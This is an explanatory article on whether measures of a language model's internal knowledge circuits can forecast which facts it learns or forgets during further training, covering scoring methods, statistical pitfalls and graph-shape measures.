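# Can internal circuit measures predict which facts a language model will learn or forget?

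## What circuits are and what it would take to forecast learning

A large language model is a neural network trained on a very large body of text to predict how a passage continues. Developers often train a finished model again on newer or more specialised text. The model then learns some of the new facts well and others badly, and can no longer answer some questions it could answer before. Several recent studies look for the reason in circuits, small parts of the model's internal computation that account for most of its performance on a particular task. Researchers have not settled whether circuit measurements can predict which facts a model will learn or lose, but if they can, developers could use them to plan training.

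In *How Do Large Language Models Learn Concepts During Continual Pre-Training?*, Yao, Li and colleagues (2026) gave 1,000 real concepts, half of them concrete (dog) and half abstract (love), invented names that no model could have seen in training, but kept the facts about them realistic. They trained GPT-2 Large, a small older model, for ten passes over a text that stated 3,075 of these facts in about thirty wordings each. They then tested 500 of the concepts with wordings absent from the training text. The gains varied widely, with no clean split between learned and unlearned concepts. After further training on unrelated biographies of invented people, the losses varied widely too. Even among the fifth of concepts with the largest gains, the later drop in score ranged from about 14 to about 26 on the model's raw scoring scale. The training regime was the same for all the concepts, so the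 difference must lie in the facts, the names, or what was already inside the model.

### Facts and further training

A fact in this literature is a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (dog, is capable of, running). To test whether a model has learned a fact, researchers give it an unfinished sentence, such as "A dog has the ability to", and measure how strongly it predicts "run" as the next word. A concept is a subject together with all the facts about it in the dataset. The invented concepts had about three facts each.

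A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position it computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. As *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) sets out, a linear map produces these logits from the model's final internal state, and a function called softmax turns them into probabilities that add up to one:

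$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$ and $p_i$ is its probability. If one token's logit rises by 1 and the others don't change, the odds of that token grow by a factor of $e$, about 2.7. A fall of 14 would cut the odds by a factor of more than a million. In practice the other logits also change, so the actual change in probability can be much smaller or larger.

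Training adjusts a model's weights to raise the probability of the token that actually comes next in the text. Continual pretraining applies the same objective to new text after a model's main training. Researchers save copies of the model during training, called checkpoints, and compare them. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) used a family of models with 154 checkpoints each in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*. Forgetting here means that the right answer's score falls between a checkpoint saved before some later training and one saved after it. This can happen because old and new facts share the same weights, so changes that suit the new text can spoil computations that the old facts relied on.

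### The model as a graph

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which process text through a stack of layers. Each layer contains several attention heads, which carry information from earlier positions in the text to later ones, and one feed-forward layer, which transforms the information at each position separately. Every component adds its output to a running total, and later components read from that total. In the notation of Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Circuits in Pretrained Transformers*, an attention head in layer $l$ therefore receives

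$$\text{Input}_l = I + \sum_{l'<l}\Big(M_{l'} + \sum_{j} A_{l',j}\Big)$$

where $I$ is the encoded input text, $M_{l'}$ the output of the feed-forward layer in layer $l'$, and $A_{l',j}$ the output of that layer's $j$-th attention head. Because the input is a plain sum, each term in it can count as a separate connection, or edge, from one component to another. A researcher can switch off or replace one edge and leave the rest alone. The whole model becomes a graph in which almost every component feeds every later one.

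A circuit is a small part of this graph that reproduces the model's behaviour on a given task more or less by itself. Tigges and colleagues use the example of a sentence in which John and Mary go to a store and John gives a drink to someone, which the model should complete with "Mary". To test a proposed circuit, they run the model on this sentence but replace the values on every edge outside the circuit with values from a second sentence, in which Mary is the giver. If the model still predicts "Mary", the circuit is faithful. Circuits often contain under 5% of a model's edges, so the test often corrupts over 95% of them, and passing it is fairly strong evidence that the circuit can do the task. It is weaker evidence that the circuit contains everything the model normally uses, and Tigges and colleagues acknowledge that there is no definitive test for this.

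A knowledge circuit is a circuit whose task is recalling a fact. In the John and Mary sentence, the model can copy the answer from the text, but to complete "The official language of France is" it has to use something it stored in training. Yao, Zhang and colleagues looked for knowledge circuits in GPT-2 Medium, covering 14 types of relation. They counted an answer as right if it was among the model's ten top-ranked tokens. With less than 10% of the graph, the circuits kept on average over 70% of the model's performance on the facts used to find them, while random circuits of the same size scored zero on separate test facts. Results varied widely between relations. On the facts used to find it, the circuit for countries and their languages, with 329 edges, lost no performance, but the one for the inside colour of fruits kept only a fifth of the right answers. Some facts may not have a compact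 circuit, or the search may have missed it.

That study covered only knowledge already stored in the model. *How Do LLMs Acquire New Knowledge?* (Ou, Yao and colleagues, 2025) followed knowledge circuits while models were still learning. The 2026 experiment with invented names extended the idea to a concept circuit, a single circuit for all the facts about one concept. Both used EAP-IG, a fast, approximate way of scoring how much each edge matters. Researchers can then describe a circuit's shape with numbers such as its density, the share of all possible edges that it has. These numbers are the candidate predictors of what a model will learn or forget.

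### When the measurement happens

A forecast is a prediction made only from measurements taken before the outcome, and tested on facts that were not used to build it. In *Data science is science's second chance to get causal inference right*, Hernán, Hsu and Healy (2018) also require the inputs of medical predictions to precede the outputs in time, whatever the causal links between them. A circuit measure can be taken before the model has seen the fact, after it has learned the fact but before later training, or at the same time as the outcome.

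A forecast of how well a model will learn a fact has to use a measure taken before the model has seen that fact. Circuits are hardest to use at this stage. Tigges and colleagues warn that circuits from early checkpoints, where the model does a task poorly, are "generally not meaningful". A model that has never seen an invented name can't recall its properties, so there is no recall for a circuit to reproduce. The forecast would have to rely on something that already exists, such as the circuits for related facts or the model's familiarity with the subject. Results from Ou and colleagues give some reason to think this can work. They trained models on invented facts about people, such as their university and employer, and the models learned new facts about familiar subjects more efficiently than facts about wholly new ones. Such familiarity can be measured before training starts, though it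 isn't a measure of circuit shape.

Once a model has learned a fact, it can recall the fact and has a circuit for it. A measure of that circuit, taken before any later training, can forecast forgetting. Yao, Li and colleagues used this approach to choose which facts to rehearse, extracting the circuits once, at the last checkpoint of the learning stage. The same measure comes too late to forecast learning, because how well the model learned the fact may have shaped the circuit.

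A measure taken before the model sees a fact could in principle forecast forgetting as well, but it has more time to become outdated. *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?* (2026) compared the circuit of a one-billion-parameter LLaMA model before continual pretraining with its circuits after each pass through the new text, and found that the overlap dropped sharply within the first pass and kept falling. The starting circuit might still constrain the outcome of training, but the circuit that later training damages will no longer be the same one.

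A measure taken at the same time as the outcome can describe learning but not forecast it. Ou and colleagues extracted circuits at successive checkpoints and found that the important edges became fewer and more dominant as the models' recall improved. This is informative about how learning proceeds, but because the circuit and recall are measured together at each checkpoint, there is no outcome left to predict. A measure taken partway through learning can forecast the remaining gain, provided the forecaster doesn't count the gain already made as a successful prediction.

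### Correlation, forecast and cause

Most of the evidence on circuits and learning comes as Spearman rank correlations, written $\rho$. To compute one, list the concepts in order of circuit density and number them, list them again in order of forgetting and number them again, and compare the two sets of numbers. If the orders match exactly, $\rho$ is 1; if one is the reverse of the other, it is −1; if they have no tendency to rise or fall together, it is near 0. When there are no ties,

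$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where $n$ is the number of concepts and $d_i$ the difference between concept $i$'s two ranks. Take five concepts that rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on density and 2, 1, 4, 3, 5 on forgetting. Four of the differences have size 1 and the last is 0, so $\rho = 1 - 24/120 = 0.8$. Only the order counts, which suits a comparison between a share of edges and a change in logits, since nobody has reason to expect a straight line between them. The coefficient is easy to overrate, though. If both quantities follow a joint bell curve, a $\rho$ of 0.5 means that, of two concepts picked at random, the one with the denser circuit is also the more forgotten about 67 times in 100. Guessing gets 50.

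A correlation, a forecast and a cause are separate claims, and Sosa and Betancourt (2026), in *Statistics in the Age of AI*, write down what each of the last two aims at. Let $X$ be the circuit measures of a fact and $Y$ the amount the model later forgets. A forecaster wants a rule $f$ that makes the expected error

$$E\big[\ell(Y, f(X))\big]$$

as small as possible, where $\ell$ scores the error and the average runs over the facts on which the rule will be used. Those are new facts, perhaps of a different kind and in a different model. A correlation over the 500 concepts already tested does not settle how the rule would do there. Nor does it settle whether the rule would beat a cheaper one, based for example on how often the fact appears in the training text.

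A causal claim concerns $E[Y(1) - Y(0)]$, the average difference between what the model would forget if the circuit were altered and what it would forget otherwise. Only one of these outcomes happens for any one fact, so the evidence has to come from an intervention or from strong assumptions about what else differs between facts. Predicting an outcome is not enough to establish a causal effect. For example, a previous hospital stay helps predict which heart patients will die, but Hernán and colleagues point out that nobody would try to save patients by no longer admitting them to hospital.

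The same gap appears inside transformers. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 small models to judge strings of brackets. The training strings fitted two rules equally well: that opening and closing brackets are equal in number, or that they nest properly. The string ")(" satisfies the first rule but not the second. Some models had attention heads that tracked nesting errors on familiar strings, and these models were more likely to apply the nesting rule to unfamiliar ones. Li and colleagues then disabled the attention patterns by forcing the heads to attend equally to all earlier positions. In models with one type of head, use of the nesting rule fell, as one would expect if the heads helped to carry it out. In models with the other type it rose, so those heads predicted use of the rule even though they hindered it.

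This result comes from toy models and compares one finished model with another, whereas a forecast of learning has to compare facts within a single model before more training. Still, it shows that a correlation between dense circuits and forgetting is not enough to conclude that density makes facts fragile. It also removes the common objection that a measure cannot be useful for such forecasts unless it captures the real mechanism.

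The distinction matters more for some uses of a forecast than for others. An accurate forecast is enough for someone who wants to know which existing knowledge an update puts at risk, so that they can test that knowledge first. A forecast could also help them choose which old facts to rehearse by mixing some of the original examples into the new text, a technique called replay. Space for old examples is limited, and the choice has to come before the damage. Finally, a forecast could identify new facts that the model is likely to learn badly, so that they can be repeated more often. But these last two uses assume that the extra training works on the facts it goes to. Sosa and Betancourt describe the corresponding mistake in medicine, where a system recommends treatment for the patients at highest risk, although they may not be the ones who benefit most. Similarly, a fact at high risk might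 be lost whether or not anyone rehearses it. Researchers can test this by giving copies of the same model the same update, rehearsing different facts in each, and comparing how much each copy retains.

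## Scoring how much of a fact was learned or forgotten

Any forecast of learning or forgetting needs a number to aim at, and the usual numbers come from scoring the same fact three times. Let $s_0$ be the score of the right answer before the model trains on the fact, $s_1$ its score after that training, and $s_2$ its score after later training on something else. In the experiment with invented names, Yao and colleagues call the rise $s_1 - s_0$ the learning degree of a fact and the fall $s_1 - s_2$ its forgetting degree. For a concept with $n$ facts they take the averages:

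$$L = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (s_{1,i} - s_{0,i}), \qquad F = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (s_{1,i} - s_{2,i})$$

Averaging hides how much forgetting varies across a concept's facts. If the scores for a concept's three facts fall by 0, 18 and 18, its forgetting degree is 12, the same as if each had fallen by 12.

The score can be a raw logit (which Yao and colleagues used), a log-probability, or whether the model answers correctly. The choice of score can change which facts count as well learned.

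### What each score hides

A raw logit has no fixed zero. If every logit at some position rises by the same constant $c$, the probabilities stay exactly as they were:

$$\frac{e^{z_i + c}}{\sum_j e^{z_j + c}} = \frac{e^{c}\,e^{z_i}}{e^{c}\sum_j e^{z_j}} = p_i$$

If later training lowered every logit by 10, every fact would have a forgetting degree of 10, even though the model's predictions had not changed. An offset that is the same for all prompts would not affect a rank correlation, because it does not change the ranking of the concepts. But the offset can differ between prompts, which can put facts in the wrong order.

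Subtracting the logit of a wrong answer cancels the offset $c$. Yao and colleagues searched for circuits using the difference between the logits of the right object and an object from another concept, but they scored learning and forgetting with the raw logit. Log-probabilities also remove the offset, since $\log p_i = z_i - \log \sum_j e^{z_j}$. Offsets don't explain the whole pattern, because Yao and colleagues repeated their main analyses with log-probabilities and again found positive correlations between circuit shape and the degrees of learning and forgetting, and between the two degrees.

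Log-probabilities have their own weakness, because equal changes can have very different effects on how often the model gives an answer. A rise from −20 to −10 increases an answer's probability from about one in 485 million to one in 22,000, so the model will still almost never give it. A rise from −2 to −0.1 is about a fifth as large but increases the probability from 14% to 90%.

A log-probability can also fall for reasons unrelated to the fact. If the new training text rarely contains the word "run", the model may assign it a lower probability after every prompt. *Less Loss, Fixed Weights* (2026) examines this possibility for general web text by estimating how much of a model's loss a single fixed adjustment to its final predictions could recover. It also notes that an adjustment tailored to one text can make any model, including the original, look better on that text. For single facts,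 a simpler control is to score the same answer after other subjects. If the log-probability of "run" has fallen equally after all of them, the model has changed how it uses the word, and its knowledge of dogs may be intact.

Top-1 accuracy counts an answer as right if it is the model's highest-ranked token. This is closer to what a user sees, but a fall in probability from 0.9 to 0.4 may not change the score, while a fall from 0.40 to 0.38 can count as a complete loss. The result also depends heavily on the format of the test. In a second experiment, Yao and colleagues taught GPT-2 Large recent real-world facts and then trained it on the invented biographies. Afterwards, the right token ranked first on only 1.9% of the test prompts and in the top five on 7.2%. On a multiple-choice test with four options, accuracy fell from 92% before the biographies to 40% after them. Guessing would give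 25%, which suggests that the model still knew a modest part of the facts.

A fourth score counts the answers that were right before the later training and wrong after it. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, argue for this score because facts are not interchangeable. For example, recalling one American president does not make up for forgetting another. Average accuracy lets gains cancel losses, so a model that loses 100 correct answers out of 1,000 and gains 100 others shows no change. *Self-Preservation in Language Models* (2026) divides the losses by the number of answers that were right to begin with, which gives the rate needed to forecast forgetting. This rate is unreliable when few answers were right to begin with, so the paper sets a minimum number.

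Lucky guesses complicate this count. A model that guesses among four options both times will go from right to wrong on about 19% of questions ($\tfrac14 \times \tfrac34$) without having known anything. With $k$ options and accuracy $a$, Harmon and colleagues estimate the share of questions the model really knows as

$$a_{\text{true}} = \frac{k a - 1}{k - 1}$$

The 40% above becomes 20% under this formula. They also subtract the losses that guessing would produce from the observed losses. Both corrections assume that the model guesses evenly, and the second also assumes that its guesses before and after are independent. A model that keeps the same guessing habits would lose fewer lucky answers than the second correction assumes, so the correction would remove some real losses.

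A single comparison of two checkpoints is noisy even without guessing. *Temporal Sampling for Forgotten Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) tracked answers to competition maths problems during training and found that many switched back and forth between right and wrong. Recall of facts may be steadier than mathematical reasoning, but scoring several neighbouring checkpoints and averaging the scores takes little extra work.

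### The built-in link between learning and forgetting

Yao and colleagues report that concepts with larger learning degrees also tend to have larger forgetting degrees, and they interpret this as a trade-off between strong learning and stability. However, $s_1$ enters both degrees with the same sign. Suppose that across concepts $s_0$, $s_1$ and $s_2$ are completely independent, with variance $V$ for $s_1$ and $v$ for each of the others. Then

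$$\operatorname{Cov}(s_1 - s_0,\; s_1 - s_2) = \operatorname{Var}(s_1) = V$$

and each degree has variance $V + v$, so

$$\operatorname{corr}(L, F) = \frac{V}{V + v}$$

If $V$ and $v$ are equal, the correlation is 0.5, and if $V$ is four times $v$, it is 0.8. If the scores follow bell curves, the rank correlations are about 0.48 and 0.79. Facts that are learned more can therefore appear to be forgotten more simply because of how the scores are calculated. *When normalization induces correlation* (Fukutani, Hampton and colleagues, 2026) derives the general form of this result for biological data. In its simulations, subtracting a shared random quantity from two unrelated ones produced correlations of around 0.5, and larger samples made the estimates of this false correlation more precise but did not remove it.

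Real scores are not independent, and the size of the built-in correlation depends on how much later training reorders the facts. The correlation is $\tfrac12\sqrt{1-r}$ if all three scores have equal variance, $s_0$ is uncorrelated with the other two, and $s_1$ and $s_2$ correlate at $r$. That gives 0.35 for $r = 0.5$ and 0.16 for $r = 0.9$.

The problem seems serious in the invented-names experiment. Among the fifth of concepts with the largest learning degrees, the mean logit was 21.27 after learning and then fell by an average of 20.95, to about 0.3. Zero isn't a special value for a raw logit, so this doesn't show that the model had lost the knowledge. But when the fall is almost as large as the starting score, forgetting degree is nearly equal to $s_1$. Yao and colleagues argue that the wide spread of values within this group reflects a real property of how the model encodes concepts,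 but independent scores would be spread out too. The problem also affects their correlations between circuit shape and forgetting, since a circuit measure that rises with $s_1$ will tend to rise with both degrees.

Part of the shared middle-checkpoint score reflects real differences between concepts. Concepts that scored higher had further to fall, but that doesn't make them more fragile. The rest is noise. Yao and colleagues tested 1,586 facts with one prompt each, so a concept's score rests on about three prompts. If a wording happens to suit the model at the middle checkpoint, both the learning degree and the forgetting degree go up. *Assessing the Relationship between the Baseline Value of a Continuous Variable* (Chiolero, Paradis and colleagues, 2013) describes a remedy from medical statistics, which is to use a second, independent measurement of the shared score. Here that would mean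 computing learning degree with one set of wordings and forgetting degree with another, which would remove the shared noise and keep the real differences in score.

To deal with the difference in height, a forecaster can predict the final score and include $s_1$ as a covariate:

$$s_2 = a + b\,s_1 + c\,X$$

Here $X$ is a circuit measure such as density, and $c$ shows whether facts with equal scores after learning end up with different scores when their circuits differ. Predicting the fall $s_1 - s_2$ from the same covariates gives the same $c$ with its sign reversed, so using the difference adds no information.

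Adjusting for the first score, $s_1$, can also mislead. *Dangers of including outcome at baseline as a covariate* (Sorjonen, Ingre and colleagues, 2023) simulated people whose ability never changed. When a trait was merely correlated with ability, adjusting for a noisy first score often made the trait appear to predict change, even when the test was fairly reliable. The same can happen with facts. Suppose that well-learned facts tend to have dense circuits. Among facts with the same $s_1$, those with dense circuits will then tend to be truly well learned, while more of the others will have scored well because the wording happened to suit the model. The scores of those others will tend to fall at the next test, so dense circuits will seem to protect facts even if the model forgot nothing. This bias is in the opposite direction to the reported finding that dense circuits go with more forgetting.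 If that finding still held after the adjustment, noise in $s_1$ would be a poor explanation for it, unless the circuit measure shared the same noise.

Another option is to report the share of the gain that the model retained, $(s_2 - s_0)/(s_1 - s_0)$. This puts strongly and weakly learned facts on one scale, but it becomes erratic when the gain is close to zero, so researchers have to exclude such facts by a rule fixed in advance. Correlating this share with learning degree is also unsound, because learning degree is its denominator.

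A link between a fact's starting score and its later change can be real. In stroke research, where many patients recover roughly 70% of the movement they could regain, critics attributed a similar correlation to shared terms. Goldsmith, Kitago and colleagues (2022), in *Arguments for the biological and predictive relevance of the proportional recovery rule*, reply that the spread of the scores helps distinguish a real link from an artifact. Noise alone leaves $\operatorname{Var}(s_2)/\operatorname{Var}(s_1)$ at about 1. If every fact kept 30% of its score, the ratio would fall to 0.09 and the link between starting score and loss would be real. A floor that stops scores from falling further would also shrink the ratio, so Goldsmith, Kitago and colleagues compare rival explanations by how well each predicts cases held out of the analysis.

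### When the answer goes but the fact remains

All of these scores depend on the model's outputs for particular prompts. Three studies from 2026 show how far those outputs can differ from the knowledge still stored in the weights.

In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) taught Qwen3-4B, a four-billion-parameter model, twenty invented facts one after another, such as that a metal called Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10 °C. In one condition, the model trained on the same statement of each fact in two formats. In the other, it trained on 24 varied examples of each fact, including rewordings, questions with answers, and consequences of the fact. After learning the twentieth fact, the model correctly answered 1% of new questions about the first nineteen if it had trained on repeated statements, and 46% if it had trained on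 varied examples.

They also tracked the log-probability of one standard sentence for each fact, rescaled so that 0 was its value in the original model and 1 was its value just after training on the fact. They ran the sequence three times and counted a fact in a given run only if training had first raised its sentence's log-probability by more than 0.05. Under repeated statements, the model ended up failing every question about the fact in 54 such cases, yet the sentence's log-probability kept a median of 69% of its gain. Under varied examples, this happened in only three cases, too few to compare. Of the 327 wrong answers in the 54 failed cases, 225 contained material from a fact taught later, so the model seems to have answered with the wrong fact more often than it failed to recall any fact.

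This is good evidence that a model can completely fail to answer without having completely lost the facts, but it does not show that the facts were recoverable. O'Neill and colleagues acknowledge that they used one sentence per fact and did not extract the lost answers by other means. Part of the retained gain could also come from familiarity with the sentence's wording. Scoring a matching false sentence, in which the metal melts when heated, would show how much of that gain was specific to the fact.

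In a further experiment, the model learned one of 24 facts and then ten others, with the training format varied separately for the first fact and the later ones. Switching the later facts from repeated statements to varied examples raised retention of the first by about 38 percentage points, while changing the format of the first fact made no clear difference. Repeated statements also moved the weights further, which may account for some of this gap. Either way, a forgetting degree depends on both the fact and the update that follows it, and a circuit measured beforehand contains no information about which update that will be.

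Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning of Language Models*, studied whether outputs or internal representations change first. They trained small transformers on sequences from an artificial grammar in which each symbol could expand in, for example, six interchangeable ways, then trained them further on sequences that used only three of the six. The models soon stopped producing the omitted expansions, but they continued to treat them as equivalent to the others when they appeared in the input for orders of magnitude more training steps.

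Luo and colleagues propose an explanation based on how training moves the weights. The algorithm they used takes steps of a roughly fixed size, set by the learning rate $\eta$. If the steps all point the same way, the weights move a distance proportional to $\eta t$ in $t$ steps; if the directions are random, the distance grows only as $\eta\sqrt{t}$. The number of steps needed to cover a given distance is therefore proportional to $1/\eta$ in the first case and $1/\eta^2$ in the second. When they varied the learning rate, the suppression of outputs followed the first rule and the decay of representations followed the second. At a tenth of the learning rate, suppression would take ten times as long and decay a hundred times as long.

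They found a similar gap in a model trained on English and French and then on English alone. The model stopped writing French long before 100 steps of English-only training, but its representations of French sentences began to degrade only after about 100. If French returned to the training text before that point, the model recovered it immediately, but afterwards its ability to relearn French dropped markedly. Larger models that write code showed the gap only in some cases. None of these experiments tested individual facts, so it is uncertain how well the timing carries over to them. Still, the results suggest that a forgetting degree measured early in an update may mostly reflect suppression, while the same score measured much later may reflect something else.

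A test can understate how well a model learned a fact, because the model may be unable to produce the fact when the wording changes. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, trained two copies of a 410-million-parameter model on invented countries and capitals. In the first stage, one copy saw 1,000 facts only as statements, and the other saw the same facts in five forms, including questions and commands. In the second stage, both copies trained identically on 1,000 new facts, all written as statements. Both could then complete "The capital of X is" more than 99% of the time. On the list entry "- Capital of X:", a form neither had seen, the copy trained only on statements scored 0.0% and the other scored 97.7%. The statement-only copy still scored zero after four times as much training on the new facts.

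To find the cause, they intervened on the "context state", their term for the model's internal state at the last position before the answer. They gave the failing copy the list entry but replaced its context state, at an early layer, with the one that the full statement produces. Accuracy rose from 0 to 96.3%. The reverse swap cut accuracy on the statement from 99.7% to 2.3%. A state taken from a question about a different country, or even about a currency, worked almost as well, so the swap did not work by supplying the answer. In another experiment, they shifted the context state only while the model was learning the new facts, without changing the training sentences. Accuracy on "The capital of X:" rose from 2.4% to 94.3% with no intervention at test time, compared with 10.0% for a random shift of the same size.

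These were controlled facts in fairly small models, and Jang and colleagues don't claim that the context state explains every failure of recall. A 1.5-billion-parameter model from another family already completed the list entry correctly 60% of the time without any help. Still, the result is a strong reason to test each fact with more than one wording. Across sixteen wordings, the accuracy of the copy trained only on statements rose from 2% when only the last word before the answer matched the training sentence to 97% when the last four did. The roughly thirty training wordings per fact in the invented-names experiment should reduce this problem, but some relations may still have had test wordings closer to the training text than others.

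### Which scores to report

The main outcome should be the log-probability of the right answer, averaged over several unseen wordings with different endings. Researchers should publish $s_0$, $s_1$ and $s_2$ for every fact as well as the differences, so that others can check whether the shared term affects the results. Analyses of learning should predict $s_1$ with $s_0$ as a covariate, and analyses of forgetting should predict $s_2$ with $s_1$ as a covariate. A second version of each score should subtract the log-probability of the same answer after unrelated subjects, to remove general changes in how likely the model is to give that answer.

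A study should also report the share of previously correct answers that the model lost, averaged over neighbouring checkpoints, and the number of answers used to calculate it. If the test is multiple choice, the study should correct this share for guessing. For facts whose gain passed a threshold fixed in advance, the share of the gain that the model retained is a useful supplement.

Facts that fail all of these tests need one more check before they are called erased. The check that takes the least compute is to briefly retrain a copy of the model on the lost facts and on new facts of the same kind, and see whether it learns the lost ones faster. Scores for deliberate knowledge removal need such a check even more, because removal is supposed to keep suppressed knowledge from returning.

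## Extracting a circuit and describing its shape in numbers

A forecast also requires a number that describes each circuit. To get one, researchers score every edge in the model, keep the most important ones, and summarise the graph those edges form. Choices at each step can change the number.

### Scoring the edges

The most direct way to measure an edge's importance is to change what it carries. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, give a model a clean input, such as "Tirana, the capital of", and a corrupted input that calls for a different answer, such as "Brasilia, the capital of". In exact patching, the researcher repeats the clean run with one edge carrying its value from the corrupted run, and records how far this lowers the logit difference:

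$$M = \text{logit}(\text{Albania}) - \text{logit}(\text{Brazil})$$

Patching takes a separate run of the model for every edge and every prompt. If the three inputs of each attention head are counted separately, GPT-2 Small has 32,491 edges and GPT-2 Large, the model in the invented-names experiment, has about 811,000. Patching every edge in GPT-2 Large once for each of the 1,586 test facts would take about 1.3 billion runs, or 15 days per checkpoint at 1,000 runs a second.

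Gradient methods need less computation. A gradient measures how fast $M$ changes as a value inside the model changes slightly, and a single backward pass through the network gives the gradients for all edges. The simplest method, edge attribution patching (EAP), multiplies the gradient on the clean input by the difference between the clean and corrupted values. It fails where $M$ has levelled off. Suppose a component's output rises evenly from 0 to 1 as the input moves from corrupted to clean, and $M$ is twice that output, capped at 1. The gradient at the clean input is 0, so EAP gives the edge from that component a score of 0, even though corrupting the edge would lower $M$ from 1 to 0.

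EAP-IG, which Hanna and colleagues introduced, averages the gradient over a series of blends between the two inputs. Let $x$ and $x'$ be the clean and corrupted inputs, written as vectors, $a_u$ and $a'_u$ the outputs of component $u$ on them, and $h_v$ the input to component $v$. With the loss $L = -M$, the score of the edge from $u$ to $v$ is

$$S(u \to v) = (a'_u - a_u)^{\top} \int_0^1 \frac{\partial L\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)}{\partial h_v}\, d\alpha$$

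In practice, researchers replace the integral with a sum of five steps:

$$S(u \to v) \approx (a'_u - a_u)^{\top}\, \frac{1}{5} \sum_{k=1}^{5} \frac{\partial L\big(x' + \tfrac{k}{5}(x - x')\big)}{\partial h_v}$$

In the example with the ceiling, the gradient of $M$ at the five steps is 2, 2, 0, 0 and 0, which averages 0.8, so the edge scores 0.8, close to its true effect of 1. An edge with a positive score supports the right answer, and an edge with a negative score works against the right answer. To score an edge for a concept, the researcher averages the edge's scores over the concept's facts. Yao and colleagues extracted circuits for 7,140 real-world concepts from GPT-2 Large in 83 minutes on one GPU, or about 0.7 seconds per concept.

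The approximation is good, but its quality varies by task. Hanna and colleagues found correlations above 0.8 between EAP-IG scores and exact patching scores on six tasks in GPT-2 Small. Exact patching had no clear advantage over EAP-IG on the task of naming a capital's country, which is the closest of the six to recalling facts. On the John and Mary sentences, however, EAP-IG circuits levelled off at about 60% of the model's performance, while circuits from exact patching passed 80%.

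A component's score depends on the corrupted input as well as the formula. Because the score contains the factor $a'_u - a_u$, a component that behaves the same on both inputs scores zero, even if recall depends on it. Contrasting Tirana with Brasilia will therefore miss many of the components that process the words "the capital of". Yao and colleagues say they made the corrupted input by swapping the right object for an object from another concept. But the object is not part of the prompt, so this swap alone would leave the two prompts identical and every score at zero. The corrupted runs must have used other text, perhaps the prompt about the other concept. If so, the measured shape of a concept's circuit depends partly on which other concept the researchers happened to pick.

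### Where to cut

The next step is to rank the edges by the absolute value of their scores, so that edges working against the right answer also count. Yao and colleagues keep the smallest set of top-ranked edges, $C$, for which

$$\frac{\bar M_C}{\bar M_{\text{model}}} \ge \tau$$

Here $\bar M$ is the logit difference averaged over the concept's facts, and $\tau$ is 0.7 in the main analysis and 0.8 in a check. If the full model has an average difference of 10 on three facts, a circuit with differences of 12, 9 and 0 passes at $\tau = 0.7$, although it has lost one fact completely.

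A low threshold may leave out edges that the model needs, but raising it makes circuits larger and their shapes more alike as they approach the whole model. Yao and colleagues found that thresholds of 90% or more often gave overly large circuits. Tigges and colleagues required 80% and searched only among circuits with up to 5% of the edges. Ou and colleagues fixed the number of edges for each model so that the circuit preserved over 70% of performance. For GPT-2 Small, they kept 8,000 edges, about a quarter of the total.

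The choice can affect a forecast. When Yao and colleagues moved from 70% to 80%, the correlation between learning and density barely changed, but the correlation between learning and the spread of eigenvector centrality fell from 0.44 to 0.32.

Taking the smallest set that passes is also a problem, because adding edges can make a circuit worse. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) describes a prompt for which a circuit of 31 edges came within 27% of the model's behaviour, while some larger circuits missed by around 80 times the size of that behaviour. Such extremes are rarer in averages over many prompts, but a concept circuit uses only about three. Wu and colleagues judge a circuit by the worst result at its own size or any larger one. A study of concept circuits could use the same rule to avoid choosing a small circuit that passed by chance.

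### Five measures of shape

Take a circuit with $n$ components and $m$ edges, and ignore the direction of the edges. Its density, or share of possible edges, is

$$D = \frac{2m}{n(n-1)}$$

Yao and colleagues treat high density as a sign of redundant connections.

The $k$-core of a graph is what remains after repeatedly deleting every component with fewer than $k$ neighbours. A component's core number $c_i$ is the largest $k$ at which it survives, and the mean k-core is the average

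$$\bar c = \frac{1}{n} \sum_i c_i$$

Network researchers use the mean k-core as a proxy for resilience, since a deeply connected core should withstand the loss of some parts. This may not apply to circuits, because further training changes weights throughout the model rather than deleting components one by one. Yao and colleagues also found more forgetting where the mean k-core was higher.

Eigenvector centrality gives a component a high value if its neighbours have high values. The values $x_i$ solve

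$$\lambda x_i = \sum_j A_{ij} x_j, \qquad \sum_i x_i^2 = 1$$

where $A_{ij}$ is 1 if components $i$ and $j$ share an edge and 0 otherwise, and $\lambda$ is the largest number for which a solution exists. The measure of shape is the standard deviation of these values:

$$\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n} \sum_i (x_i - \bar x)^2}$$

A large spread suggests that a few hubs dominate the circuit. The equation is useful only if the edges have no direction, because information in a transformer flows forward without loops, and the only possible $\lambda$ for a directed graph without loops is 0.

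Global efficiency averages the inverse of the shortest distance $d_{ij}$ between every two components, counting 0 for pairs with no connection:

$$E = \frac{1}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i \ne j} \frac{1}{d_{ij}}$$

High efficiency means that a signal can get from most components to most others in few steps.

A star and a chain, each with six components and five edges, show how these four measures differ. In the star, one component connects to the other five, and in the chain, the components form a line.

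| Measure | Star | Chain |
|---|---|---|
| Density | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Mean k-core | 1 | 1 |
| Spread of eigenvector centrality | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| Global efficiency | 0.67 | 0.58 |

The star and the chain each have 5 of 15 possible edges, so their density is the same. In the star, five pairs are one step apart and ten are two steps apart, so its global efficiency is $(5 + 10/2)/15 = 0.67$. In the chain, the numbers of pairs at distances one to five are 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1, so its global efficiency is $(5 + 2 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.2)/15 = 0.58$. The star's centre has a centrality of 0.71 and its outer components have 0.32 each. Centrality in the chain ranges from 0.23 at the ends to 0.52 in the middle.

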